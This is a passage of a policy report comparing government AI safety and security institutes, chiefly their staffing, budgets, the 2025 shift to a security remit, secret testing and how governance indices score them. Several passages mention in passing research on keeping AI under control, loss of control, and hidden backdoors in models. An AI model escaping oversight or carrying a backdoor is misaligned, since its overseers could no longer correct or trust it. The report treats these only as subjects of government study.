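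The third difficulty is specific to agencies that enforce rules. On 29 July 2026, a month before the institute's formal launch, BNetzA became Germany's market surveillance authority for the EU's AI Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), so it now checks whether AI systems on the German market comply with the Act. The BSI also has enforcement powers, in information security. In a statement to parliament, it welcomed the close link that the new law creates between its expertise and BNetzA's surveillance (BSI, 2026).

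A developer might therefore hesitate to tell the institute about a weakness in an unreleased model. The EU AI Office, not BNetzA, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, but Pralle and colleagues describe how BNetzA could use what it had learned through the institute to ask the European Commission to act against a developer. Developers could then fear the institute as they would a regulator, even though, unlike the EU AI Office, it could not require them to hand over a model.

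The government says that the institute is not a regulator, which helps, but the people in the nucleus still have their regular jobs at the agencies. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies and keep information about particular developers to itself. This would work if the institute had its own staff. In the present phase, the agencies' employees staff it, and an official who has read a confidential test result will still know it when they return to enforcement work. BNetzA could assign people who do no enforcement and keep their files separate, though this would give up part of the saving that made the design attractive.

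France has less of this problem because none of INESIA's four members has a central role in enforcing the AI Act, as BNetzA does. But ANSSI supervises the security of critical operators and PEReN works for regulators, so the separation is not complete there either.

### Counting borrowed staff

The same arrangement can produce very different headcounts. Suppose that the BSI lends an institute 20 people for half their time and BNetzA lends it 10 people full time:

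| What the researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|
| People on the institute's own payroll | 0 |
| Everyone who works on its tasks | 30 |
| Full-time equivalents | 20 |

All three figures are correct. The first makes the institute look as if it has no staff, and the second counts a half-time tester the same as a full-time one at UK AISI. If the researcher then adds the BSI's own AI staff to reach a national total, the 20 people from the BSI are counted twice. Leaving out borrowed staff to avoid this would mean they aren't counted at all.

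Past work causes the same problem. LNE reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, in fields such as language, images and robotics. It published that figure within days of INESIA's opening, so almost all of the evaluations must predate the institute. Crediting them to INESIA would give it about 50 times as many evaluations as UK AISI, which had tested just over 30 advanced models by 2026. The comparison would also be misleading because checking an image-recognition system is a different job from testing a frontier model.

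Figures for computing power can mislead in the same way. When Indian officials announced the country's institute, they also announced access to more than 18,000 graphics processors, the chips that most AI models run on. These belong to the wider IndiaAI programme, and the figure doesn't show how many the institute can use for a test.

A fair count would record who pays each person, how much of that person's time goes to the institute, and who can set the person's tasks. To compare two countries, a researcher should add up full-time equivalents across all the agencies, counting each person once. To compare how quickly two institutes could respond to a new model, the researcher should count only the people each institute can direct that week. Germany may do fairly well on the first measure, but its institute could be close to zero on the second if the agencies keep control of their staff.

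It also matters whether the agencies replace the people they lend. In the example above, the BSI lends the equivalent of ten full-time staff. If it doesn't replace them, Germany gains ten people testing AI but loses as many from its other cybersecurity work.

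## What did the turn to security in 2025 change?

The German institute's reliance on a cybersecurity agency fits a wider change that began on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June, and the International Network did so in December. For comparing capacity, the names matter less than whether the institutes' remits and their staff's work changed.

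### What the governments announced

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute's new name was meant to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as AI's use in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and a partnership with Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

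Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He kept one older concern, writing that the government could not ignore risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

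Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used harsher language on 3 June, complaining of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security and promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the renamed centre was to assess the AI systems of American companies and of the country's adversaries, check the adversaries' systems for backdoors, and follow the international competition in AI. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which was awkward because the centre belonged to a network that includes the EU's AI Office. A week later Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, confirmed that the centre would stay within NIST.

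The Commerce Department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but did not list subjects to drop. Other risks could qualify, but the risk that a model could escape human control is harder to demonstrate in advance than its ability to help with a cyberattack. The American task list has no equivalent to Kyle's commitment to study that risk.

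In November 2024, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance" in their *Mission Statement*. The UK government announced the group's present name on 9 December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and attributed the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the group's old name. The Network did not adopt "security" either, perhaps because ten governments could agree more easily on "measurement".

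The American centre's remit stayed the same when it was renamed a second time. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, dates the presidential order behind the renaming to September 2026. Apart from the new term, the centre's task list on NIST's website is almost the same as in June 2025. The only other substantive difference is that the list now has the centre working with "NIST staff" rather than NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

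### Did the work change?

| Body | Before its 2025 renaming | After it |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Misuse, harm to society, safeguards, loss of control | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, influence on people's views, society's resilience |
| US CAISI | Draft guidance on managing misuse, testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Published tests of Chinese models, guidance on evaluation methods, standards for AI agents, more testing agreements |

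UK AISI mostly kept working on the subjects in its 2023 founding paper. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools tests from before and after the renaming, so the institute evidently treats them as one series. Work on keeping AI under control seems to have grown. The Alignment Project opened five months after Kyle's speech, and the institute invited research on "oversight and control of these highly capable systems" through its first Challenge Fund, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

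What the institute published about AI's effects on society changed more. Kore and Dhawan report in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that it replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and deleted references to "unequal outcomes". These terms lead to different research. Someone studying resilience might ask whether a hospital can keep running when an AI system fails, while someone studying unequal outcomes would ask which patients the system treats worse. The institute still funds research on resilience. Kore and Dhawan also argue that the new remit excludes AI's long-term impact, but the grants for alignment and control count against that.

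The American centre's published work changed more. Early on, it published guidance for developers on managing the misuse of their own models. Since the centre was renamed, most of the evaluations on NIST's news list have been of Chinese models.

However, the list leaves out private tests. According to unnamed sources cited by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, the administration told the centre in 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The order apparently still allowed reports on Chinese models. Six weeks after Hsiao's article, the centre and UK AISI published their joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The centre has signed new agreements to test American models, so the published evaluations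 alone could give the false impression that it had lost interest in them.

The public can still read about the centre's methods but can no longer read most of its findings on the strongest American models. ABC News went too far when it reported on 8 November 2026 that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Sixteen days later NIST released the centre's draft guidance on measuring uplift. In October the company Scale AI had published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, as part of a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

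### Institutes founded around and after the turn

Germany's government put security first from the start, since its National Security Council made the founding decision and concentrated on cyber risks. Pralle and colleagues describe proposals that would tie the institute closely to national security bodies and widen its work to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to loss of control. Germany may therefore move from a narrow security remit to a broad one, the opposite of what critics feared in Britain.

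France put its institute under the defence and security secretariat two weeks before Kyle's speech, so the turn to security did not begin only in London or Washington. Institutes' names are also weak evidence of this turn, because the French *sécurité* and the German *Sicherheit* can each mean either safety or security. Pralle and colleagues use both English words for the German institute.

Australia announced its institute nine months after Kyle's speech and kept "safety" in the name, but its job adverts describe work much like the British institute's. Sorting institutes by name would put these two in different groups and reveal little about what either does.

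### Narrowing, relabelling or political cover?

Some critics thought the change would narrow the British institute's work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle answered that bias work continued elsewhere, such as in the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This answers only part of the objection. The scheme supports ways of reducing bias, but finding out whether an unreleased frontier model discriminates requires access to the model, and UK AISI is the British body with that access.

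The AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried instead that the partnership with Dstl was a sign that the British government was turning to frontier AI for defence. The evidence for this is thinner. Kyle described the laboratory's role as helping to assess what models can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses, and a government can test a model for risks in these fields without adopting it as a weapon.

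Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming in the United States marked "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and competition. The centre's new tasks support the point about competition, but they don't show that it gave up work on risk, since most of them still concern tests and security.

British ministers presented the change as little more than a new name. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change" and told Parliament in a written statement that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". FedScoop judged that the American body's primary role "appears to be more or less the same", but it was reporting on the announcement, not on later work. Ministers had an obvious reason to reassure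 staff and companies, so the continuity in UK AISI's tests is better evidence than their statements.

In Britain, the turn to security looks largely like a relabelling. If the institute had done little work on bias, Kyle could exclude the subject without disrupting much of what it did. But the exclusion could still affect later work, because a tester who notices that a model discriminates now has less reason to investigate.

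A third possibility is that the new names protected the institutes from politicians who disliked the old names. At the Paris AI summit, days before Kyle spoke in Munich, US Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Fortune (2025) noted the similarity between Kyle's message and the American one. The timing and similarity are suggestive, but they don't establish why Kyle chose the name.

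The American case for this view is stronger. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credited bipartisan support with preserving the institute's "core mission under a new name". According to IFP, the administration later asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in 2027, compared with the $10 million Congress had allowed for 2026. Nobody can know whether Lutnick would have closed a body that still had "safety" in its name.

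Even if the name protected the centre, it did not keep the centre independent. ABC News reports that a new director lasted only days in April 2026 and that the next one resigned within months. The head of NIST has been acting director since, and the White House has had the centre's officials report to it informally. Supporters hope this arrangement will bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, while critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the AI industry.

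### Figures that span 2025

A count of publications from before and after 2025 may combine different kinds of work. Suppose an institute published twelve reports in 2024, eight on security and four on bias, and twelve in 2026, all on security. The annual total is unchanged, but the number of security reports rose by half and the number on bias fell to zero. Counting each subject separately would show both changes.

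The date of the change also differs between countries. UK AISI worked under its new remit for more than ten months of 2025 and the American centre for just under seven, so their totals for that year combine work under the old and new remits in different proportions. A search for "CAISI" alone would also miss the American documents that NIST issued under the centre's first name or its third.

Results from repeated tests are easier to compare across the 2025 turn to security than counts of reports are. If an institute gives successive models the same cyber tasks under the same conditions, their success rates remain comparable even if the institute changes its name.

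### Work that nobody outside can see

How much an institute publishes depends on how much work it does and how much of that work it may release. If an institute runs 20 tests one year and publishes 10, then runs 30 the next year and publishes 5, its work has grown by half, but outsiders see only that its published output has halved.

US President Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has only a consulting role,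 through the commerce secretary.

The White House also kept the resulting voluntary framework secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for information and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

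Some secrecy is sensible. Even before 2025, UK AISI kept parts of its methods confidential so that developers could not game its tests. Canada's institute has since argued for "selective disclosure", as the AI Security Institute describes it. Evaluators would state a test's purpose and method but withhold material that could help an attacker, such as data on weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. On that principle, an institute could publish how many models it tested, and in which areas, without revealing what it found, and these totals would make it much easier to compare institutes.

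Comparing the institutes alone would leave out their partner agencies. UK AISI works with Dstl, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. US CAISI works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, and its own mandate covers only "unclassified" evaluations. IFP expects that other agencies would help build the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

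A comparison of UK AISI with US CAISI therefore sets a large part of the UK's visible testing against what may be a small part of the US total. The gap between their budgets probably exaggerates the gap between the two governments' testing capacity, but no outsider can say by how much. Counting the NSA's whole workforce would greatly overstate US capacity, since most of its employees have nothing to do with testing AI, but leaving the agency out would omit those who do test it. Researchers can only record that this capacity exists and that its size is unknown. How much it matters also depends on who is asking, because a classified benchmark is of little use to a partner government whose officials have no clearance to see it.

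## What do budgets, staff and publications show in each type?

Even the figures that governments do publish mean different things in different institutes, so a researcher has to check each indicator against each type.

### Seven indicators in four types

The table shows what seven common indicators track in each type of institute. "Capacity" means that an institute with a higher figure can usually do more of its main work. "Something else" means the figure tracks a different quantity, named in the cell. "Nothing" means the figure could double without the institute becoming better at its work.

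| Indicator | In-house evaluator | Standards and measurement body | Research-funding programme | Coordination network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Capacity: most of it pays for testing | Something else: how the parent agency divides its money | Capacity: money is what the programme hands out | Nothing: the members pay for the work |
| Technical staff | Capacity: testing needs skilled people | Capacity: so does writing test methods, though outsiders help | Nothing: the researchers work elsewhere | Nothing: the testers work for the members |
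| Computing power | Capacity: long tests need it | Nothing: a guideline needs very little | Something else: what grantees can run | Something else: what the members or the country own |
| Access agreements | Capacity: early testing depends on them, while developers honour them | Something else: the experience behind the guidance | Nothing, unless they cover grantees | Something else: one member's relations with developers |
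| Evaluations published | Something else: how much the government lets the institute reveal | Something else: whether it tries out its own methods | Something else: what interests the grantees | Something else: work the members might have done anyway |
| Guidance adopted | Something else: how useful outsiders find its tools | Capacity, but years late and shared with other bodies | Nothing: it writes little or none | Something else: the members' own authority |
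| Grants made | Something else: interest in outside research | Nothing: grants are not its work | Capacity to choose and pay for projects, not to get results | Nothing, unless it has its own fund |

None of the seven indicators tracks capacity in more than two types of institute, and none tracks it in a coordination network. The French and German institutes would rank low on these figures, however capable their member agencies were.

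The number of published evaluations does not track capacity in any type of institute. The American centre's count fell in 2026 because of a decision about publication, which Congress began to question in August, according to ABC News. Adding up national totals might also count joint work twice. Canada and Australia jointly lead the International Network's research on AI-generated content. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists the Network's July 2025 research agenda on the subject among the Canadian institute's achievements, and Australia could list the same document.

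A standards body's budget is hard to separate from its parent's. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement in the 2026 fiscal year, and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI work through US CAISI. The centre could therefore receive less than $10 million. The $55 million figure is the better starting point for comparing work on AI measurement, and the $10 million figure is better for comparing testing.

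A centre's budget and its parent agency's budget can also move in opposite directions. Gates and Szakal (2026) report in *NIST Budget Update* that the administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. (The Institute for Progress, or IFP, puts the request at $27 million.) The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, about 14 per cent. NIST planned to protect its AI work from the cuts, but a centre that borrows statisticians and measurement scientists from the rest of the agency might still be affected.

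An evaluator's budget can be a poor guide to its staff numbers. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at US CAISI at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the centre's regular $10 million would pay for 28 technical employees, with nothing left for managers or computing. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff. At the US rate, 100 would cost $35 million, less than half of UK AISI's budget. The rest has to cover support staff, computing, grants and other purchases. British testers may also cost less than American ones, so the same sum could pay for more of them.

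Computing is the hardest input to quantify, partly because some of the computing UK AISI uses is probably not in its budget. DSIT's spending plans for 2026–27 list the expansion of the AI Research Resource, a national programme of computers for AI research, under a separate part of the department (DSIT, 2026).

### Three budgets compared

A ranking of the British, American and Canadian institutes by budget has to start by separating annual sums from multi-year ones.

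UK AISI had £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year. DSIT plans to give it £60 million in each of the next four years to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025), but says these figures are a guide and may differ from its final spending. The £120 million that HM Treasury announced on 24 October 2026 is additional, but the announcement did not say what period it covers. The money would raise the institute's annual budget by half, to £90 million, if spread evenly over four years, or triple the budget for a single year if it all came in that year.

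US CAISI's regular budget for fiscal 2026 was up to $10 million. IFP counts $15 million as available because it includes $5 million, half of the centre's two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The loan period ended on 30 September 2026, so the centre can't count on that $5 million again. IFP also points out that the fund made the loan for a narrower purpose than the centre's current tasks.

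Canada's institute started with what the government called an "initial budget" of C$50 million, an average of C$10 million a year. In June 2026 the government promised the same amount again.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, using an exchange rate from October 2026. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million. This matches the Associated Press's statement that the American centre has an eighth of the British budget, so that comparison leaves out both the American loan and the new British money. The order below does not depend on an exact rate for the Canadian figures, only on a Canadian dollar being worth less than an American dollar but more than half of one.

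| Measure | UK AISI | US CAISI | Canada's institute | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular annual budget | £60m (about $80m) | $10m at most | C$10m | UK, US, Canada |
| With the American loan | £60m | $15m | C$10m | UK, US, Canada |
| With the new Canadian money, if it lasts five years | £60m | $10m | C$20m | UK, Canada, US |
| Budget per million of public spending | £44 | $1.40 | C$17 | UK, Canada, US |
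| Money spent on running tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | UK very probably first, the rest unclear |

Britain comes first on every budget measure. The order of Canada and the United States depends on which year and which funds the researcher counts. Canada overtakes the United States if it spends its second C$50 million over five years and the American centre's budget stays at $10 million. The United States returns to second place if Congress grants the $28 million the administration requested.

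The shares of public spending use rounded totals for 2025–26: £1.35 trillion for the United Kingdom, $7 trillion for the US federal government and C$580 billion for the Canadian federal government. Only the British total covers every level of government, which makes the American and Canadian shares look larger by comparison. Including states, provinces and cities raises the totals to roughly $11 trillion and C$1.4 trillion and lowers the shares to about 90 cents and C$7 per million, but the ranking does not change.

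The United States comes last on this measure by a wide margin because its federal budget is so large. The centre would need about $120 million a year to match Canada's share of federal spending. The share shows how much priority a government gives its institute, but it is a poor guide to what the institute can do, because the cost of running a test does not depend on how much the country spends on its military or pensions.

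None of the three governments publishes what its institute spends on running tests, so the last row relies on limits. UK AISI would outspend the American centre's entire $15 million if it spent about £11 million, less than a fifth of its budget, on testing. It very likely does, because testing is its main work. In Canada, the C$27 million for CIFAR leaves C$23 million of the original budget, or C$4.6 million a year, for the policy office and the National Research Council's 13 projects, only some of which concern testing. The American centre would spend more on tests than Canada if it used 46 per cent of its regular budget for them. It may well do so, because much of its recent output is evaluations.

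Other bodies also receive money to address the same risks. In the package that included UK AISI's £120 million, HM Treasury announced £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £60 million for using AI agents in cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These three sums total £295 million, almost two and a half times what the institute received. The biosecurity initiative's new laboratory will also get up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which a comparison of government budgets would leave out. This support does not increase UK AISI's capacity to test models, but it does increase Britain's ability to deal with the dangers those tests reveal, so whether to count it depends on whether the question is about the institute or the country.

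### What would US CAISI's tasks cost?

IFP based its main estimate on the tasks US CAISI had been given in the AI Action Plan and by the commerce secretary, rather than on a comparison of whole budgets. It worked out how many people each task would need and multiplied by the cost per person. It set the staffing levels by talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and looking at comparable institutes, including UK AISI.

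The cost of a person starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. IFP multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's accounts, to cover the other costs of employing someone, which gives about $350,000. For a fully equipped centre, the four groups of tasks then cost:

| Tasks | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing experts on frontier AI into government | $3.5m |
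| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7m |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2m |
| Total | $52.0m |

The estimate then adds leaders and support staff, at one for every six to ten technical employees, and 10 per cent of staff costs for overheads. It adds 10 per cent of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. If the $52 million consists only of staff costs, these ratios give a total of between $74 million and $79 million. IFP's figure is "up to $84 million", so it is best read as the top of a range.

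A limited version of the centre would cost $26 million. It could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write baseline standards and hold two meetings a year with outside groups. It could not organise hackathons or do much to protect companies' AI systems from theft. The full version could test far more often, work closely with the intelligence agencies and help run a centre where banks and utilities report attacks that used AI. The administration's 2027 request is close to the cost of the limited version. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made it more important to test models' hacking skills.

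The method is easier to check and dispute than a bare total, which is its main advantage. IFP seems too optimistic, though, in expecting test suites to run "for many years" before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. One of UK AISI's simulated attacks is already too easy for the strongest models, which suggests that tests need updating sooner. If the centre had to keep rebuilding its tests, the $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards would be a permanent and perhaps growing cost.

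IFP chose other assumptions to keep the estimate low. It included few people for testing general ability, because companies already do that well, and it says research on hidden backdoors could usefully employ many more people. It also applied one salary to everybody, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, envisaged a different purpose and list of tasks for an enlarged American centre than IFP did. It estimated that the centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The FAS design includes dedicated high-security computing facilities, while IFP allows only about $6 million a year for computing. If the government spread the set-up cost over five years, the FAS centre would need $98 million to $210 million a year during that time. The two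 estimates use the same method, and even the cheapest version in either costs more than the $15 million the centre had.

### Recomputing the $850 million

IFP estimates that the US centre would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same fraction of its government budget on it as Britain spends on UK AISI. IFP does not state which budget totals it used, and the result depends heavily on them.

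The calculation divides UK AISI's budget by British public spending and multiplies the result by American public spending. It needs no exchange rate, because the British share is a pure fraction. With £66 million, £1.35 trillion and $7 trillion, it gives:

66 million ÷ 1.35 trillion × $7 trillion ≈ $342 million

That is two-fifths of IFP's figure. Other reasonable choices move it in both directions:

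| UK AISI's annual budget | American spending counted | Equivalent for US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| £60m (2026–27 plan) | Federal, $7tn | $311m |
| £66m (2025–26) | Federal, $7tn | $342m |
| £66m (2025–26) | All levels of government, $11tn | $538m |
| £90m (if the new £120m lasts four years) | Federal, $7tn | $467m |
| £180m (if the new £120m comes in one year) | Federal, $7tn | $933m |

Only the last row comes near $850 million, and IFP wrote before the Treasury announced the new money. IFP would get $850 million if it took total British spending to be about £545 billion. That is far below all public spending but not far from what government departments spend on day-to-day services, which excludes state pensions, most other benefits and debt interest. IFP may therefore have used departmental budgets for Britain but all federal spending for the United States. A figure of $300 million to $550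 million is easier to defend for the period IFP was writing about.

The qualitative point still holds after the correction, because even $311 million is more than 20 times what the American centre had. But nobody has shown that the centre could use that much well, and IFP's own costing suggests that it could do everything on its list for about a quarter of that amount.

### Another institute's budget or one's own tasks?

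For US CAISI, the two kinds of comparison give almost the same answer. Its $15 million is 19 per cent of UK AISI's £60 million and 18 per cent of the $84 million that its own tasks would cost. The results agree partly because IFP used UK AISI to estimate how many staff the American tasks would need. If UK AISI employs more or fewer people than its work requires, the American estimate may be wrong in the same direction.

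Canada's original annual budget is less than an eighth of UK AISI's, but a shortage of money probably did not limit CIFAR's programme in its first year and a half. By March 2026, CIFAR had announced only a small part of its C$27 million. More money would have helped Canada build a testing team, but Canada had not given CIFAR that job. A researcher who judged the programme only against the British budget would recommend enlarging a grant fund that was still mostly uncommitted.

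Comparing institutes' budgets is still useful as a warning sign. If two institutes both test frontier models and one has an eighth of the other's money, a legislator has good reason to ask how the smaller one manages. The ratio alone doesn't show whether it is underfunded, other agencies pay for part of its work, or it tests fewer models.

Comparing each institute's budget with the cost of its assigned tasks can't rank countries, because each government sets its own tasks. Two fully funded institutes may differ enormously in capacity if one has to test every frontier model weekly and the other only has to produce an annual survey. US CAISI's $15 million covers 18 per cent of the cost of the full version of its task list and 58 per cent of the limited version, so the administration could more than triple the share covered just by cutting tasks.

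## How do existing indices count AI safety institutes?

Several research groups rate countries on how they govern AI. An outsider who can't find out what an institute spends on tests might use these ratings instead, but the ratings differ widely in how they count institutes. In one index, the top eight countries all have an institute or something like it. In others, having an institute hardly affects a country's score.

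### Twenty-four countries and 130 questions

The most detailed assessment is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in Beijing in November. Its researchers looked for public evidence on 24 countries, including every member of the International Network except Kenya and the EU. They credited France, Germany and Italy with the EU's AI Act, so EU law still affects the assessment.

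The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. The answers feed into 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions that range from institutions to cooperation with other countries. On each indicator, a country falls into one of five tiers, which from highest to lowest are S, A, B, C and D. Each tier has its own list of required answers, and the country gets the highest tier whose list it satisfies, rather than a tier based on its total number of yes answers.

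The group gives countries no total score or rank, and warns against reading the results as a judgement of any country's capacity. It reports the share of countries in tier S or A on each indicator, and describes these countries as having "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds reach that level for setting standards and nearly half for safety research. For red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and other evaluation, the share is below 40 per cent, or nine countries at most. Only about a fifth reach it for controls on how companies deploy AI.

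One of the organisations that wrote the assessment, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), is an AI safety institute. Its dean, Zeng Yi, led the work with Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. China is one of the 24 countries assessed, and one indicator rewards countries for publishing safety benchmarks, which Beijing-AISI does. This conflict of interest is fairly mild, because the assessment doesn't rank countries and the group published its rules in full.

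### What is a "yes" worth?

One of the seven questions under coordination and regulation is whether a country has "a national AI safety institute or equivalent". An institute alone earns a country tier C. Tiers B and A depend on whether the country has a coordinating body or a regulator, and on what those bodies have produced, so a country can reach either tier without an institute. Tier S requires a yes to all seven questions.

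Founding an institute can therefore raise a country from D to C or from A to S, but not from B to A. A country counts as having stable arrangements only if it is rated A or S. More than half of the 24 countries meet that threshold on this indicator, and the number would be the same if every institute closed.

Other indicators give more information about what an institute does. The table shows how the published rules apply to imaginary countries that each have one institute and no other relevant body, law or company.

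| The country's only body | Coordination and regulation | Safety research | Red teaming and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator that publishes tests of models and agents | C | B or A | A |
| Evaluator that keeps all its tests secret | C | B | D |
| Standards body with a risk framework and guidance on testing | C | B | C |
| Funder with a research budget and a published risk report | C | A | D |

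The open evaluator's research tier depends on whether its budget and test reports count as research. The rules also leave it unclear whether voluntary access agreements count as an arrangement for testing models before release. If they do, the open evaluator rises to S on red teaming and the secret evaluator rises to C.

Canada resembles the funder in the last row. Tier A for safety research requires a national research body or programme, a report on AI safety or risk published since 2024, and either dedicated funding or an official method for assessing risk. CIFAR's programme provides the research and the funding, so any official risk report would qualify Canada for tier A. A government with a research programme, a report, funding and a risk assessment method could reach tier S without testing any models.

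The rules thus separate a country's research funding from its model testing, which a single score would combine. They do not do this for individual institutes. For red teaming, the researchers accepted results from any domestic institution and searched the documents companies publish about their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests could therefore put the United States in tier A even if US CAISI had never tested anything. The Vector Institute's study of 11 leading models might count for Canada in the same way.

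Rating the whole country does have an advantage when the institute is a coordination network. If France's national testing laboratory publishes a suitable test, France gets the credit, and nobody has to decide whether the testers belong to INESIA.

### What the tiers hide

The scoring takes almost no account of an institute's size. One published red-team result earns the same yes as UK AISI's work on more than 30 models. Dedicated public funding is also a single yes-or-no question, so Britain's £60 million a year counts the same as Canada's C$10 million. Germany's institute formally started work on 31 August 2026, the last day the assessment covers, and an institute on its first day can earn the same yes as one that has been testing models for almost three years.

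The tiers can also exaggerate small differences. A country with a national safety laboratory, dedicated research funding and an official method for assessing risk, but no published report since 2024, would get tier B for safety research. A country that has published one report but has none of these other things would get the same tier. If the first country then published a report, it would move directly from tier B to tier S.

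The World Internet Conference group chose not to count or weight anything. There is a good case for this, since a count of evaluations would have put France far ahead of Britain because of the French testing laboratory's older work. The indicator for benchmarks and datasets comes closer to measuring quality. A country can reach tier S only if foreign institutions have used its work in their own evaluations, and they are unlikely to use a poor test.

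A "no" is harder to interpret than a "yes". The group says it means only that "no corresponding evidence was found within the sources listed". It adds that countries differ in how much they disclose and that its researchers may have missed an existing arrangement. A tier is therefore best read as a minimum, especially for testing, because so much of it is secret.

### An index with a pillar for institutions

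*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, February 2025) gives institutes far more prominence. It is a composite index, which combines several indicators into a single score, and it covers 40 countries. One of its six pillars covers only national institutions.

How they scored that pillar is unclear. The index lists the method as "Public Information Survey", gives no formula, and shows the pillar's scores only in a chart. It also gives no weights for the pillars. Its framework comes from an older index by the same team, which averages its pillars. If the team did the same here, national institutions are worth up to 16.7 points out of 100.

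In the overall scores, the United States came first with 76.0, followed by Britain with 74.6 and China with 72.7. An appendix lists the institutions the team found. They are in nine countries: the top eight in the index and Argentina, which came 13th. This doesn't prove that institutes produced the high scores, since the same countries also publish a lot of research and attend many summits. But the pillar for national institutions could well have decided some countries' ranks. France, in eighth, was 5.1 points ahead of Germany, which had no institution on the list. If the pillars are weighted equally, about 31 more points in that pillar would have brought Germany level.

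The list includes bodies that a stricter count would leave out. France's entry is an "AI evaluation center", but the evidence is a May 2024 agreement in which two public bodies said they aimed to set up an evaluation programme. Argentina's entry is an Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. The government notice cited for it concerns new tools for fighting cybercrime, so the unit probably uses AI rather than testing it. The American entries include both the institute and the consortium of outside organisations that NIST convened.

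Some institutes also count more than once. UK AISI appears under national institutions, its Inspect software appears under policy instruments, and Britain's attendance at the first meeting of the International Network counts towards international participation. Japan's institute counts in the same three places, because its guide to evaluating AI safety is on the list of instruments. Each entry is reasonable by itself, but together they give a country credit three times for the decision to set up an institute.

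### Indices with little room for institutes

The older index is the AGILE Index, which rates how countries develop AI as well as how they govern it. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, none of which is specifically about safety institutes. One indicator covers whether a country has any body for governing AI. It accounts for about 3.6 of the 100 points, and a country with a regulator or a ministry's AI office would presumably score as well as one with an institute. The first meeting of the International Network is one of nine events and agreements that make up half of another small component. If all nine count equally, attending it added about 0.2 points.

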